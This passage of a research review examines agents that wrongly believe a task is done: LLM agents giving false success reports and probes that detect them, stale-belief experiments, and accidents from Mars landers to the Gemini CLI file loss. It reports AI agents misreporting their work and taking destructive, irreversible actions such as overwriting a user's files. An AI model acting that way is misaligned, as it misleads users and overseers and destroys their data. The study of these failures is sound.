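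Treating the probe's output as a belief has a more basic problem. The table compares what the probe learns to predict with what the agent would believe under two of the explanations.

| Run | Does the agent believe the task is done, if false reports are sincere? | If it is concealing failures? | Does the probe learn to raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honest report of failure | No | No | No |
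| False success report | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column matches neither of the others, so even a probe that predicts it perfectly might not show whether the agent believed it had finished.

### Whether the correction changes the report or the work

When the probe's estimate exceeds 0.5 during a run, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether it obtained the evidence the task requires. It can also make the agent revise its final report up to twice. Among agents urged not to give up, MCAIR reduced false reports from 81% to 20% of runs for Qwen3-8B, and from 58% to 18% for Gemma.

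Xu and colleagues tested the correction only on impossible tasks, where it could not turn a failure into a success. It changed what the agents reported and made them stop sooner. Qwen3-8B, for example, stopped after an average of 6.0 steps instead of 7.3. On solvable tasks, a false alarm might lead an agent to abandon good work or report a failure that had not happened. The study did not test giving the same instructions at random or in every run, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the probe.

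In one run, Qwen3-8B reported saving a summary and added that this was "hypothetical, as the document could not be accessed". After two revisions, it wrote that it had created no file. The model already had the relevant information when it wrote the first report. An agent trying to hide the failure probably would not have mentioned it, so this case fits habitual use of the usual success wording better than concealment.

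Telling Qwen3-8B to report limitations truthfully, without any correction, reduced its false reports from 81% to 33%. If the model had believed all its false reports, asking for honesty should have changed little. But the instructions also required it to disclose any substitute source, which may have changed what it counted as completing the task. An agent that summarizes related web pages instead of the requested document may have accurate beliefs about what it did but misunderstand what the user wanted.

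### When an internal state counts as a belief

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models have anything resembling beliefs, even in principle. Here, it matters less whether the word "belief" applies than whether a model has a stable internal record of success or failure that affects what it does.

A model can represent success without believing it has succeeded. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining something also represents it, but only a belief is mistaken if what it represents is false. A model that writes what a successful support agent would write might represent a refund as a novelist would in a story. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that models may represent which sentences are true and use that information when generating text. If so, measuring these representations could help people predict what a model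 will do.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's answer as a belief if it stays consistent across related questions. Larger models pass this test more often, which gives some support for saying they have beliefs. Researchers could test the refund agent the same way by asking whether the refund exists, what the customer's new balance is and whether anything remains to be done. Conflicting answers would suggest that it had no settled view.

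Researchers could get more direct evidence by training a different probe only on real successes and honestly reported failures, where the agent's belief presumably matches the outcome, and then applying it to false reports. Activations like those in real successes would favour false belief, while activations like those in honest failures would favour concealment. Xu and colleagues' data can't support this test because the successes and failures come from different tasks, so the probe might learn to recognize the task instead of the belief. The test would need agents to attempt the same tasks with both working and broken tools.

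Researchers would then have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. If those activations encode a belief that the download succeeded, reversing them should make the agent both retry the download and change its report. MCAIR's correction changes the agent's instructions instead, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found.

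## Experiments on agents with stale or incomplete beliefs

Some experimenters control the information an agent receives rather than inferring its beliefs from its reports. They change the environment while the agent is working, alter the record it relies on, or have a simulated customer leave out details, and then measure how much worse the agent does.

### How often to reconsider in Tileworld

The oldest of these experiments concern how often an agent should stop to rethink its plan. They use Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette built so that researchers could adjust both the agent and its surroundings (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). In 1991, Kinny and Georgeff compared a *bold* agent, which finishes each plan before making another, with a *cautious* agent, which reconsiders at every opportunity. They found that performance depended on how often the agent reconsidered.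 Schut and Wooldridge later tested the same two policies in a simplified Tileworld (*Principles of Intention Reconsideration*).

In Schut and Wooldridge's version, holes appear and disappear on a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. The agent moves one square at a time and heads for the nearest hole. Its *effectiveness* is its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. They varied *dynamism*, which is how fast the world changes relative to the agent, from 1 to 80, and planning time from zero to four time steps.

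When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious agent did better once dynamism passed about 28. The bold agent may have fallen behind because some holes disappeared before it reached them. A hole lasts between 240 and 960 time steps. If dynamism is the number of time steps that pass for each move, that is about 9 to 34 moves at dynamism 28, and crossing the grid can take 19. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent was hurt most, because it made a new plan before every move.

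None of these agents had a false belief about the holes. Schut and Wooldridge made the whole grid visible, and every agent updated its beliefs before each move without penalty. When a hole vanished, the bold agent knew at once but kept walking, because it didn't check its plan against its beliefs until the plan was finished. A CANPLAN2 agent reviews its goals in every cycle, so it would have dropped the goal immediately if the goal's failure condition was that the hole had gone. The experiments therefore measure how much worse an agent does when it doesn't use its correct beliefs. They can't show what happens when the beliefs are out of date.

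### Reconsidering as information ages

Schut and Wooldridge added an *adaptive* agent, which decides when to reconsider. It estimates how many holes have appeared since it last reconsidered, using the elapsed time and the rate at which holes appear. It then divides the average distance to a square on the grid by this number, and reconsiders if its target is farther away than the result. For example, if the average distance is 10 moves and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared, it reconsiders when its target is more than 5 moves away.

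When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both other agents at every level of dynamism. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It reconsidered more often in faster-changing worlds. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, even though each reconsideration then took more time. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while a slow agent is planning, so its plans need replacing sooner.

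One proposed remedy for stale beliefs is to record how old a belief is and stop relying on it after a while. The adaptive agent's rule is a form of this. It uses only the elapsed time and the rate of change, so an agent that had to look for new holes could use it too. But the agent has to know the rate. Schut and Wooldridge supplied it and kept it constant, in a world that was also fully visible and predictable. A delivery robot would need separate rates for parcels, doors and people. Checking a belief's age also won't catch one that was wrong from the start, such as a belief based on a misread door sign.

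### When each look has a cost

Schut and Wooldridge's agents incurred a penalty for planning but not for looking. If each look also carries a penalty, *Sensible Planning* uses the same test as the POMDP calculation for a single look, which is that the value of the information must exceed the penalty for getting it.

A simple case shows how the best checking rate depends on cost and on the rate of change. Suppose the delivery robot has to keep a parcel in room 4, and people remove the parcel at a rate of λ per hour. Each look costs *c*, and each hour that the parcel is missing costs *h*. If the robot looks every *T* hours and puts the parcel back as soon as it finds it missing, its expected cost per hour is roughly:

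*c*/*T* + *h*λ*T*/2

The first term is the penalty for looking. The second is the penalty for the time before the robot notices a removal, which averages half an interval. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*h*λ)).

With λ = 0.05, *c* = 1 and *h* = 10, the robot should look every two hours. If people remove parcels four times as often, it should look every hour. If a look costs four times as much, it should look every four hours. Because the best interval changes only with the square root of either quantity, a robot with a rough estimate of the removal rate will still choose a reasonable interval. The calculation assumes that the camera is reliable and that removals are rare compared with checks.

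An agent can also discover that a belief is stale without planning to check it. In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues describe a simulated robot named Milou that had to fetch potato crisps from two rooms, A and B. Its plan for reaching room A assumed that the main door was open. When Milou arrived, its sonar detected that the door was closed, and its navigation software lowered the plan's rating to 0 on a scale of 0 to 1. The other route to room A led through a cluttered corridor and was rated only 0.2, so Milou went to room B first.

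Milou's mistaken belief about the door was exposed because its plan required it to go through the door. A stale belief that a parcel has arrived is less likely to be exposed this way, because the robot has no remaining steps that depend on the parcel.

Parsons and colleagues consider the environments in most earlier work on reconsideration "rather simple" compared with Milou's. Their own evidence is one run in a simulator with moderate noise, which they note cannot replace experiments on a real robot.

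### Erasing an error from an agent's history

A language-model agent relies on a record of its own actions and the replies it received. Other software may shorten this record when it gets too long, repair it after a failed step, or pass it to another agent. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an edit removes a mistake from the record without undoing it in the world.

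Pakhomov and colleagues used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent fills the slots of a grid, such as the meals in a weekly plan. The agent uses tools to work out what belongs in each slot, then stores its choice. They froze 319 runs at a point where an agent had already stored a wrong value. They restored each run exactly and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from it with one of four versions of the history. The wrong value was still in the plan in all four versions. The score was the share of the next three unfinished slots that held the correct value at the end, and a slot with a wrong value counted as unfinished.

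| What the history contained | Correct slots at the end |
|---|---|
| The wrong value, as originally recorded | 50.1% |
| The wrong value and a neutral note | 50.6% |
| The wrong value and a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| The correct value in place of the wrong one | 43.7% |

Cleaning the history lowered the score by 6.4 percentage points compared with leaving it alone (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9), even though the cleaned history contained the correct value, which the agent could have copied into the plan.

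Of the 6.4 points lost, 2.3 came from the slot whose record had changed. One explanation for this part of the loss is false achievement, meaning that the agent believed it had already filled the slot correctly and so never went back to it. The other 4.1 points came from slots that the edit did not mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no established explanation for that loss.

Each run also had a limit of 24 steps, and 71% of the runs reached it. Runs with the cleaned history reached the limit more often (80%) than runs with the truthful note (60%), so some agents might have caught up if the limit had been higher. The limit can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was already there after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going.

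### Keeping the error on record

Another remedy is to keep past errors in the record and mark them as errors. The truthful note did this and raised the score by 15.2 points compared with the neutral note. But it also gave the agent the correct value, and further runs suggest that this mattered most. A note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 points for the full note. A note that identified the wrong action and value but gave no replacement had no clear effect.

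Software that manages an agent's history may not have the correct value, so it often couldn't write the more useful note. It can still leave the original error in place, which doesn't require the correct value and only takes up space in the history. In this experiment, leaving the error in place worked better than removing it.

Most of the note's benefit, 11.6 of the 15.2 points, came from the slot it named. In 47 of the frozen runs, the slot with the wrong value was not scored. In those runs, the note seemed to help GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Sonnet 5.

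The comparison between the note and the cleaned history also doesn't separate the effect of truth from the effect of authorship. The note arrived as a message from the user, while the false entry looked like the agent's own action. Some earlier models were better at catching an error when it appeared to come from the user. Pakhomov and colleagues say that testing a false note and a truthful correction within the agent's own record would separate the two effects.

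### A record of a change that is no longer there

Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment varied the world as well as the record. They used AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and froze 65 tasks just after an agent had successfully changed some data, for instance by sending an email. They either kept the app's original success message or replaced it with a failure message. Independently, they either kept the change or restored the database to its earlier state. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to finish the tasks, with these success rates:

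| | The change is in the database | The change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The record contains a success message** | 49% | 28% |
| **The record contains a failure message** | 38% | 45% |

When the change was missing but the record contained a success message, the record was stale, because the researchers had undone the change after the app sent the message. An agent's long-term memory can go out of date in the same way, for example if someone cancels a booking after the agent has noted that it was made. In this experiment, the stale message reduced the success rate by 17 points compared with an accurate failure message.

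A false failure message led to the opposite error, missed achievement, and reduced the success rate by 10 points. False achievement reduced it more on average, but the 95% intervals for the two reductions overlap (10 to 25 points for false achievement and 3 to 18 points for missed achievement), so the experiment doesn't establish which error is worse.

The agents did not rely entirely on the success message. When the record contained the message but the change was missing, they repeated the original request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was present, so they seem to have often noticed that something was wrong.

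Repeating a request can also do damage. In tasks where the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when the record contained a false failure message, compared with 4% when it contained an accurate success message. With real payments or orders, the customer could be charged twice.

The wording of the messages may explain part of these results, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was usually a short confirmation. Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models, and for six of them the effect of the message clearly depended on whether the change was present in the database. GPT-4o-mini, the main exception, repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every condition. A similar test on AgentCE-Bench gave a weaker result that was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

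The agents also had no particular reason to suspect that the record was old. An agent that can see a note is six months old might treat it more carefully.

### Accepting a customer's description

An agent's information can also be incomplete because a person left something out. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for customer behaviors that make agents fail. Their program repeatedly rewrites the instructions for a simulated customer and keeps the versions that lower the agent's success rate. The customer may be vague, give one detail at a time or fail to correct the agent, but may not invent facts or make the task impossible.

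In one type of failure, the customer describes the state of a device imprecisely, and the agent accepts the description instead of checking it with an available diagnostic tool. The agent then tries to fix the wrong problem, or closes the task while the device is still faulty. This failure was often associated with customers who gave little information or did not correct the agent's assumptions.

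Xie and colleagues analysed 139 pairs of runs by GPT-5.4. In each pair, the agent succeeded at a task with an ordinary customer and failed at the same task with a difficult one. Because they selected the pairs for these outcomes, they caution against using them to estimate how often any behaviour occurs, which includes this mistake.

With difficult customers, GPT-5.4's success rate on telecom tasks fell from 81.5% to 56.2%, and the rates of all seven agents tested fell by between 13 and 40 points. These drops include every type of failure, and their size depends heavily on which model plays the customer. When two other models played the customer with the same instructions, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by only 4 to 5 points, instead of 25.

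The failures seem to have been the agents' fault. Human reviewers read 30 of the failed telecom runs, judged that the customer had behaved acceptably in all of them, and found a specific error by the agent in 29.

Advani may have found few false successes in telecom because customers can test their phones. If so, these tests can prevent false successes only when the customer describes the result clearly or the agent checks an unclear description.

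An agent can also have incomplete beliefs about the goal itself. In one of Xie and colleagues' coding tasks, a customer wanted a function that describes the wind based on temperature and wind speed. The agent sent a single message asking about the units, the thresholds and the style of phrasing. The customer replied that the units weren't specified and asked for a simple phrase, but didn't mention thresholds. The agent made up its own thresholds and submitted the code. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the function returned "freezing with a light breeze" instead of "cold and gentle".

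With the ordinary customer, the agent asked a similar question, received most of the rules, asked one follow-up about the rest, and wrote correct code. The difficult customer was instructed to answer any question the agent repeated, so a follow-up could have worked there too. But in that case the agent's beliefs did not determine what φ was, and it stopped after satisfying its own guess.

### What another look can catch

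The most direct remedy is for the agent to observe the world again before stopping. For the phone, this takes one use of a diagnostic tool or one more request to the customer, either of which checks the fact in doubt directly. The results of Xie et al. and Pakhomov et al. allow a rough estimate of how much damage a compulsory check would prevent, although both groups measured the damage the errors did rather than the effect of a check.

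On AppWorld, the stale success message reduced the success rate by 17 points, so a check that always exposed it might gain about that much in runs where the change was missing. Such runs may be rare in practice. Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch themselves, because all 72 successful changes in their original runs were in the database. If each change has the same independent chance of going missing, that chance is at most about 4%, with 95% confidence. Checking a change would then raise the success rate by at most about 0.7 points on average (4% of 17). The check may not be worthwhile where an app's messages are this reliable and nobody else is changing the data.

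In the original AgentCE-Bench runs, agents declared 1,074 times that they had finished. In 393 of these cases (37%), the plan contained a wrong value that the environment had accurately confirmed as stored. Rereading the slot would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent would have found the value it expected from its record. It would have had to work out again what belonged in the slot, which meant repeating part of the task, and it might have made the same mistake again.

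## Accidents in which a system acted on a goal it wrongly took to be achieved

Researchers can reset the simulated database after a benchmark run ends in a false success report, but a system outside the laboratory may act on the same kind of mistake in a way that nobody can undo. The table describes accidents involving three spacecraft and one software agent, each with an account published by investigators, operators or users.

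| | Mars Polar Lander (1999) | Schiaparelli (2016) | Hakuto-R Mission 1 (2023) | Gemini CLI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Condition tested** | A leg has touched the ground | The lander is low and slow enough to stop braking | The lander has descended to the surface | The new folder exists |
| **Evidence behind the belief** | A brief signal stored when the legs unfolded | An altitude based on a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation | An internal estimate, after the software had rejected the altimeter | A command that the agent took to have worked |
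| **Action that followed** | The engines shut off (probable cause) | The thrusters shut off after 3 seconds | The lander descended slowly until its fuel ran out | The agent moved files, which overwrote one another |
| **True state** | About 40 metres up | About 3.7 km up | About 5 km up | There was no such folder |
| **Check that would have caught it** | Clear the stored signal before using it | Reject a negative altitude | Compare the altimeter's readings with a map of the terrain | List the folder before moving anything |

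### Mars Polar Lander and the stored touchdown signal

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander again after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander could not send data during its descent, so investigators inferred what had happened from its design and ground tests. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software had probably shut off the engines too early.

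Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they could tip the lander over, so contact on any one leg was enough to shut them off. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a flag for that leg if two readings in a row indicated contact. It was not supposed to use this information until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

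The fault began when the legs unfolded, at about 1,500 metres:

1. The jolt of unfolding makes a sensor signal contact for a few hundredths of a second. The software gets two positive readings and sets the flag.
2. The sensor returns to normal, but nothing clears the flag.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software tests the sensors and would ignore any that still signalled contact. This sensor now correctly reads "no contact", so it passes.
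4. The flag is set, the sensor has passed its test and the lander has reached 40 metres, so the software shuts off the engines.

The software tested the sensor using its current reading but decided to shut off the engines because of an old reading stored as a flag, and it never compared the two. The flag indicated that the lander had touched down, although the radar had just measured 40 metres to the ground. With its engines off, the lander would have sped up from 13 metres per second to about 22 before it hit the surface. Engineers working on a similar lander planned for 2001 fixed the fault by adding a line of code that clears the flag.

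They also unfolded that lander's legs twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures. Three of the six sensor signals would have set the flag, with at least one in each test. If each leg independently has a 50% chance of setting its flag, at least one will do so in about 88% of landings (1 − 0.5³). Six signals are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest the fault was not rare.

Requiring two legs to agree would have lowered that figure to 50%, but it would also have kept the engines running longer whenever the lander came down on one leg first. A delivery robot that fails to notice its success usually just wastes effort. Missing a real touchdown, like detecting a false one, could have wrecked the lander, so the designers could not make it safe simply by demanding more evidence.

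They did know that a sensor might give a false signal. The requirement to ignore the sensors at high altitude was meant to protect against this, but the engineers who wrote the software specification left it out. In a 1998 test, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, which might have revealed the problem. But the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring.

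More than 50 senior specialists reviewed the landing beforehand. JPL reports that they listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but that the manufacturer's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. They relied on an inaccurate description of the software, much as the software probably relied on a false record that the lander had touched down.

The board had little doubt about its conclusion but could not confirm it with flight data. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including loss of control and surface conditions the lander could not handle. The tests show what the software would have done if the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres.

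### Schiaparelli and the negative altitude

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli sent data during its descent to Mars on 19 October 2016, so there is much better evidence for what went wrong. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public summary of the official inquiry, traced the crash to the moment the parachute opened.

The lander began to swing faster than its gyroscopes could measure, so the measuring unit raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees and had the lander nearly upside down.

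Engineers had expected the flag to stay set for only 15 milliseconds. At an assumed rate of 150 degrees per second, for example, the software would add about 2 degrees of rotation in that time and would take 1.1 seconds to add 165 degrees.

The radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance *r* into an altitude *h*, the software used the estimated angle θ between the radar's line of sight and the vertical:

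*h* = *r* cos θ

The lander was hanging almost straight down, so its true altitude was close to *r*. But the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so multiplying a distance of 3.7 km by it gives an altitude of about −3.6 km.

The software released the parachute because the altitude was below a set limit. It then had to decide when to stop the thrusters, which it did by adding the lander's potential and kinetic energy and checking whether the total was below a threshold. For each kilogram of the lander, that total is:

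*E* = *gh* + *v*²/2

On Mars, *g* is about 3.7 metres per second squared. At an altitude of −3.6 km, *E* would be positive only if the lander were falling at more than 160 metres per second, and it hit the ground at only about 150 metres per second. The test set an upper limit on energy but no lower limit, so an impossible altitude passed more easily than a realistic one would have.

The thrusters therefore fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) adds that the lander activated its ground systems as if it had landed. It fell freely from 3.7 km and hit the surface about 34 seconds after the thrusters stopped.

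The software compared the radar data with its other estimates and found that they disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a faulty radar. Since the lander could not land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway once the five-second limit passed. The software did not check its orientation estimate, which implied that the radar was pointing at the sky, where it could not have received echoes from the ground.

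Tolker-Nielsen recommended several simple checks, including rejecting negative altitudes and rejecting a drop from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. Detecting the error would have helped only if the lander had another way to continue, so the inquiry board also recommended backup modes. It believed the lander might have been able to use its radar to work out which way was up and land safely.

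### Hakuto-R and the rejected altimeter

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the lander was approaching its landing site when it crossed a crater rim with a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away beneath it and the measured altitude rose sharply. *Moon Monday #129* (Mehta, 2023), which describes the company's media briefing, reports that this measurement was correct.

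The new reading differed from the software's altitude estimate by more than its designers had allowed for, so the software treated the altimeter as faulty and blocked its data from then on. The software's estimate eventually reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface.

By then the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for the final moments before touchdown. At that speed, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. It kept descending until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell. In the Moon's gravity, an object dropped from 5 km would hit the ground at about 130 metres per second.

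In this accident, unlike the other two, the engines did not shut off when the software put the altitude at zero, presumably because it required some other sign of contact. The software wrongly took an earlier step, the descent to the surface, to be complete, and the lander used up its fuel on a final approach begun 5 km too high.

The filter that rejected the altimeter was a safety measure, meant to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. It checked each reading against the software's estimate. This works when the estimate is good, but when the estimate is wrong, the filter treats a correct reading as a fault. After the software blocked the altimeter, no later reading could correct the estimate.

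A map of the crater would have shown that a sudden rise of about 3 km was to be expected on this route. The software could also have distinguished a lasting disagreement from a brief one, since a single odd reading suggests a glitch, while a long series of consistent readings suggests that the estimate is wrong. The lack of contact by the scheduled landing time was further evidence that the lander was not at the surface.

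Simulations before launch did not reveal the problem because ispace had changed the landing site and the simulations did not include enough of the terrain on the new route. Mehta reports that the company chose the final site only about a month before the launch in December 2022, and had done its extensive testing for an earlier site on a plain.

### When a measurement and an estimate disagree

Hakuto-R was lost because its software rejected sensor readings that disagreed with its own estimate. Always accepting the sensor readings would probably have saved it, but would not have helped Mars Polar Lander, whose sensor gave the false signal, or Schiaparelli, whose software combined correct radar readings with a false orientation.

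If the board was right about Mars Polar Lander, all three landers had information on board that contradicted the false belief. On one, the radar contradicted the touchdown flag; on another, the radar echoes ruled out an upside-down lander; and on the third, the altimeter contradicted the estimate of zero altitude. Another sensor might not have helped, because the programs either made no use of the conflict or attributed it to the wrong component. Designers would have had to decide in advance which other explanations the software should check when two sources disagreed, and what it should do until the conflict was resolved.

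The inquiry into the Schiaparelli crash found that the flight software behaved as expected, apart from a sign error that did not affect the outcome. Someone could have correctly proved that the software always shuts off the thrusters when it calculates a low enough energy, but the lander would still have crashed.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, had destroyed his files while moving them to a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent failed to create the folder, then ran a series of moves that overwrote all but one of the files.

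Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder while inside it and proposed creating a new one instead, as the AI Incident Database also recounts. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.

If a move command names a destination folder that does not exist, the computer may treat the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose the agent moves files A, B and C to a missing folder called "project". File A becomes a file named "project", then B overwrites A, and C overwrites B. Each command can succeed as a rename, so the agent could receive no error from these moves even though A and B are lost.

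Listing the new folder before the first move would have revealed the problem. Copying the files and deleting the originals only after comparing them with the copies would have been safer still, because the originals would survive if the agent misread the comparison at first and then checked again before deleting. A move command that refuses to overwrite existing files would also have limited the damage to one misnamed file.

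The evidence for this case is weaker than for the spacecraft, because it comes from a user's account and the agent's output instead of an independent investigation. A reader discussing *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, by anuraag2601, quoted the agent's final message, in which it referred to "my subsequent move commands, which I misinterpreted as successful". That fits a false belief, but in the same message the agent said the files were in "an unknown location", whereas the incident database describes them as overwritten. The agent seems to have been guessing afterwards at the cause, so its admission does not establish what it believed when it moved the files.

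The loss of files alone is not enough to identify this kind of mistake. In the 2026 report *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, describes asking the agent to move a folder to another drive. The move succeeded. The agent then decided to delete the old folder, but an error with nested quotation marks directed the command at the whole drive and deleted about 200 GB of data. If the user's account is accurate, the agent correctly believed it had achieved its goal, and its mistake was about what its next command would do.

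The two cases are still related. Deleting the original is a natural step after a move, but it is harmless only if the move succeeded. If the move had failed without anyone noticing, even a correctly written command could have deleted the only copy.

### Actions that cannot be reversed

If a system wrongly reports that it has issued a refund, the harm is limited if the customer complains and the company pays. The landers and the file-moving agent instead took further actions that made their errors impossible to correct. The harm therefore depends on what a system does after it wrongly concludes that it has achieved its goal, as well as on how often it is wrong.

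Most benchmarks count a failed run as one failure, however much damage the agent did. Suppose agent A wrongly believes it has succeeded in 5% of its tasks and then stops, causing 1 unit of damage each time. Agent B makes this mistake in only 1% of its tasks but then deletes the original files, causing 100 units. The expected damage per task is 0.05 units for A and 1 unit for B. B would look five times better on a benchmark that counts only false achievements, although it does twenty times as much damage on average. Researchers can measure such damage, as Pakhomov and colleagues did when they counted duplicate database entries, but they have to include it in the test.

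When an action is reversible, a designer can often reduce the harm from mistakes without making the goal test more accurate. For example, an agent can keep a backup until a person confirms the result. A lander has fewer options because it cannot wait for someone on Earth to check its altitude. Mars Polar Lander would have hit the ground a little over two seconds after its engines stopped.

Schiaparelli's software might have used the roughly 34 seconds before impact if it had kept testing whether the lander was really on the ground, as it would with a maintenance goal. The lander's accelerometer could have told the difference, since an accelerometer reads about 3.7 metres per second squared at rest on Mars and close to zero at the start of a free fall. The software would also have needed permission to restart the thrusters and a better estimate of the lander's altitude, and even then there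 may not have been time to recover.

### Why accident reports cannot give rates

People investigate or publicize these cases because something valuable was lost. The number of reports depends on how many tasks systems perform, how often they falsely believe they have succeeded, how often this causes serious damage, and how often someone reports the damage:

reports = tasks × rate of false achievement × share that cause damage × share of damage reported

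Suppose 1% of false achievements cause damage and every such case gets reported. Ten reports could then come from a million tasks with a false achievement rate of 0.1%, or from ten thousand tasks with a rate of 10%. Readers cannot tell which from the reports alone. Reports may also rise only because more people are using the systems.

Missed achievement rarely appears in such accounts. An agent that keeps checking a folder it has already filled may waste an afternoon, but this is unlikely to lead to an inquiry. The cases in the table therefore cannot show that false achievement is more common than missed achievement.

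The right check is also easier to identify after an accident than before it. Designers have to choose checks without knowing which component will fail, and each check can cause failures of its own. The altitude filter on Hakuto-R, for example, would have seemed wise if the altimeter had broken.

A success can hide the same weaknesses. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's warning flag had lasted only the expected 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have identified the other causes. The software would still have accepted negative altitudes, but the engineers would have had the landing as evidence that their design was sound.

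The fault in Mars Polar Lander's software was discovered by chance. During a test of the 2001 lander, an engineer pressed the button that simulates touchdown too early, noticed the mistake and let go. The software still sent the command to shut down the engines, well before the simulated landing.
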